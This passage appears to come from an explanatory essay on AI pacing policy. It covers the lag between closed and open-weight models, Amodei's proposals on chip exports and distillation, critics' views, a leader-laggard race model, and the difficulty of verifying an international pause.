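Sacks is right that a short lag leaves the leading developers little time to pause before open-weight models catch up. Going faster has kept them in front, but the record doesn't show that it widens their lead. Closed models seem to have improved about twice as fast since April 2024 as before, yet open-weight models have mostly stayed three to six months behind.

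Amodei shares some of this concern. Kumari reports that he accepts that the US lead limits how much democratic countries can slow down, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* says he insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake. He proposes slowing the followers too, by restricting chip exports and curbing unauthorised distillation and model theft. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* quotes his prediction that these steps would widen the American lead "significantly over the next 3-5 years".

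If blocking distillation doubled the catch-up time from six months to a year, the leaders could pause for about a year before open models caught up. That would cover the low end of Amodei's "year or two". But the effect of blocking distillation is uncertain, and chip controls might take more than a year to make much difference.

Critics in China and the United States suspect that Amodei has a commercial motive. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told the Chinese state media outlet Global Times that Amodei wants to protect his company's advantage. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that Sacks has accused Anthropic of lobbying against Chinese competitors that threaten its business. Amodei denies this. A commercial motive would not change the length of the lag.

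Others doubt that China would gain so much. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi thinks the US lead is larger than Amodei suggests, especially if the question is whether China would then push the frontier much further. This is consistent with Epoch AI's September data, in which no open model holds any of the 23 benchmark records. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) asks which capabilities a "lead" refers to, how large it is and how long it lasts. These are fair questions, because open models are one or two months behind on a coding index but about seven months behind on long cyberattacks. A three-month pause could therefore give up the lead in coding but not in cyberattacks.

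Researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute have modelled a race between a leader and a laggard. In one of the four possible outcomes, which they call Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* reports that in the model, the laggard stops sprinting once it comes to see a catastrophe as more damaging, not when it has fewer chips. This supports sharing evidence of danger with Chinese developers as well as restricting their hardware.

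The model is an imperfect guide to open-weight developers. A laggard that overtakes the leaders and publishes its weights also gives those weights to the leaders, so it can't keep the whole advantage. A Chinese developer that overtook the leaders and kept its weights private would worry Sacks and Amodei more.

### Rules that cover open developers

Some proposals would bind open-weight developers too. Amodei wants mandatory safety tests before the release of both open and closed models, and the campaign group Pause AI wants a treaty that China would also sign.

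The more developers an agreement covers, the harder it is to check. A few teams of outside evaluators might be enough to check a pause by the leading developers alone, and Anthropic has already agreed to give such evaluators access similar to an employee's. An international pause would have to cover data centres that those evaluators could not enter. The New Indian Express points out that a data centre training a new model looks the same from the outside as one answering questions about recipes. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the US use its AI dialogue with China to start preparing ways to verify an agreement.
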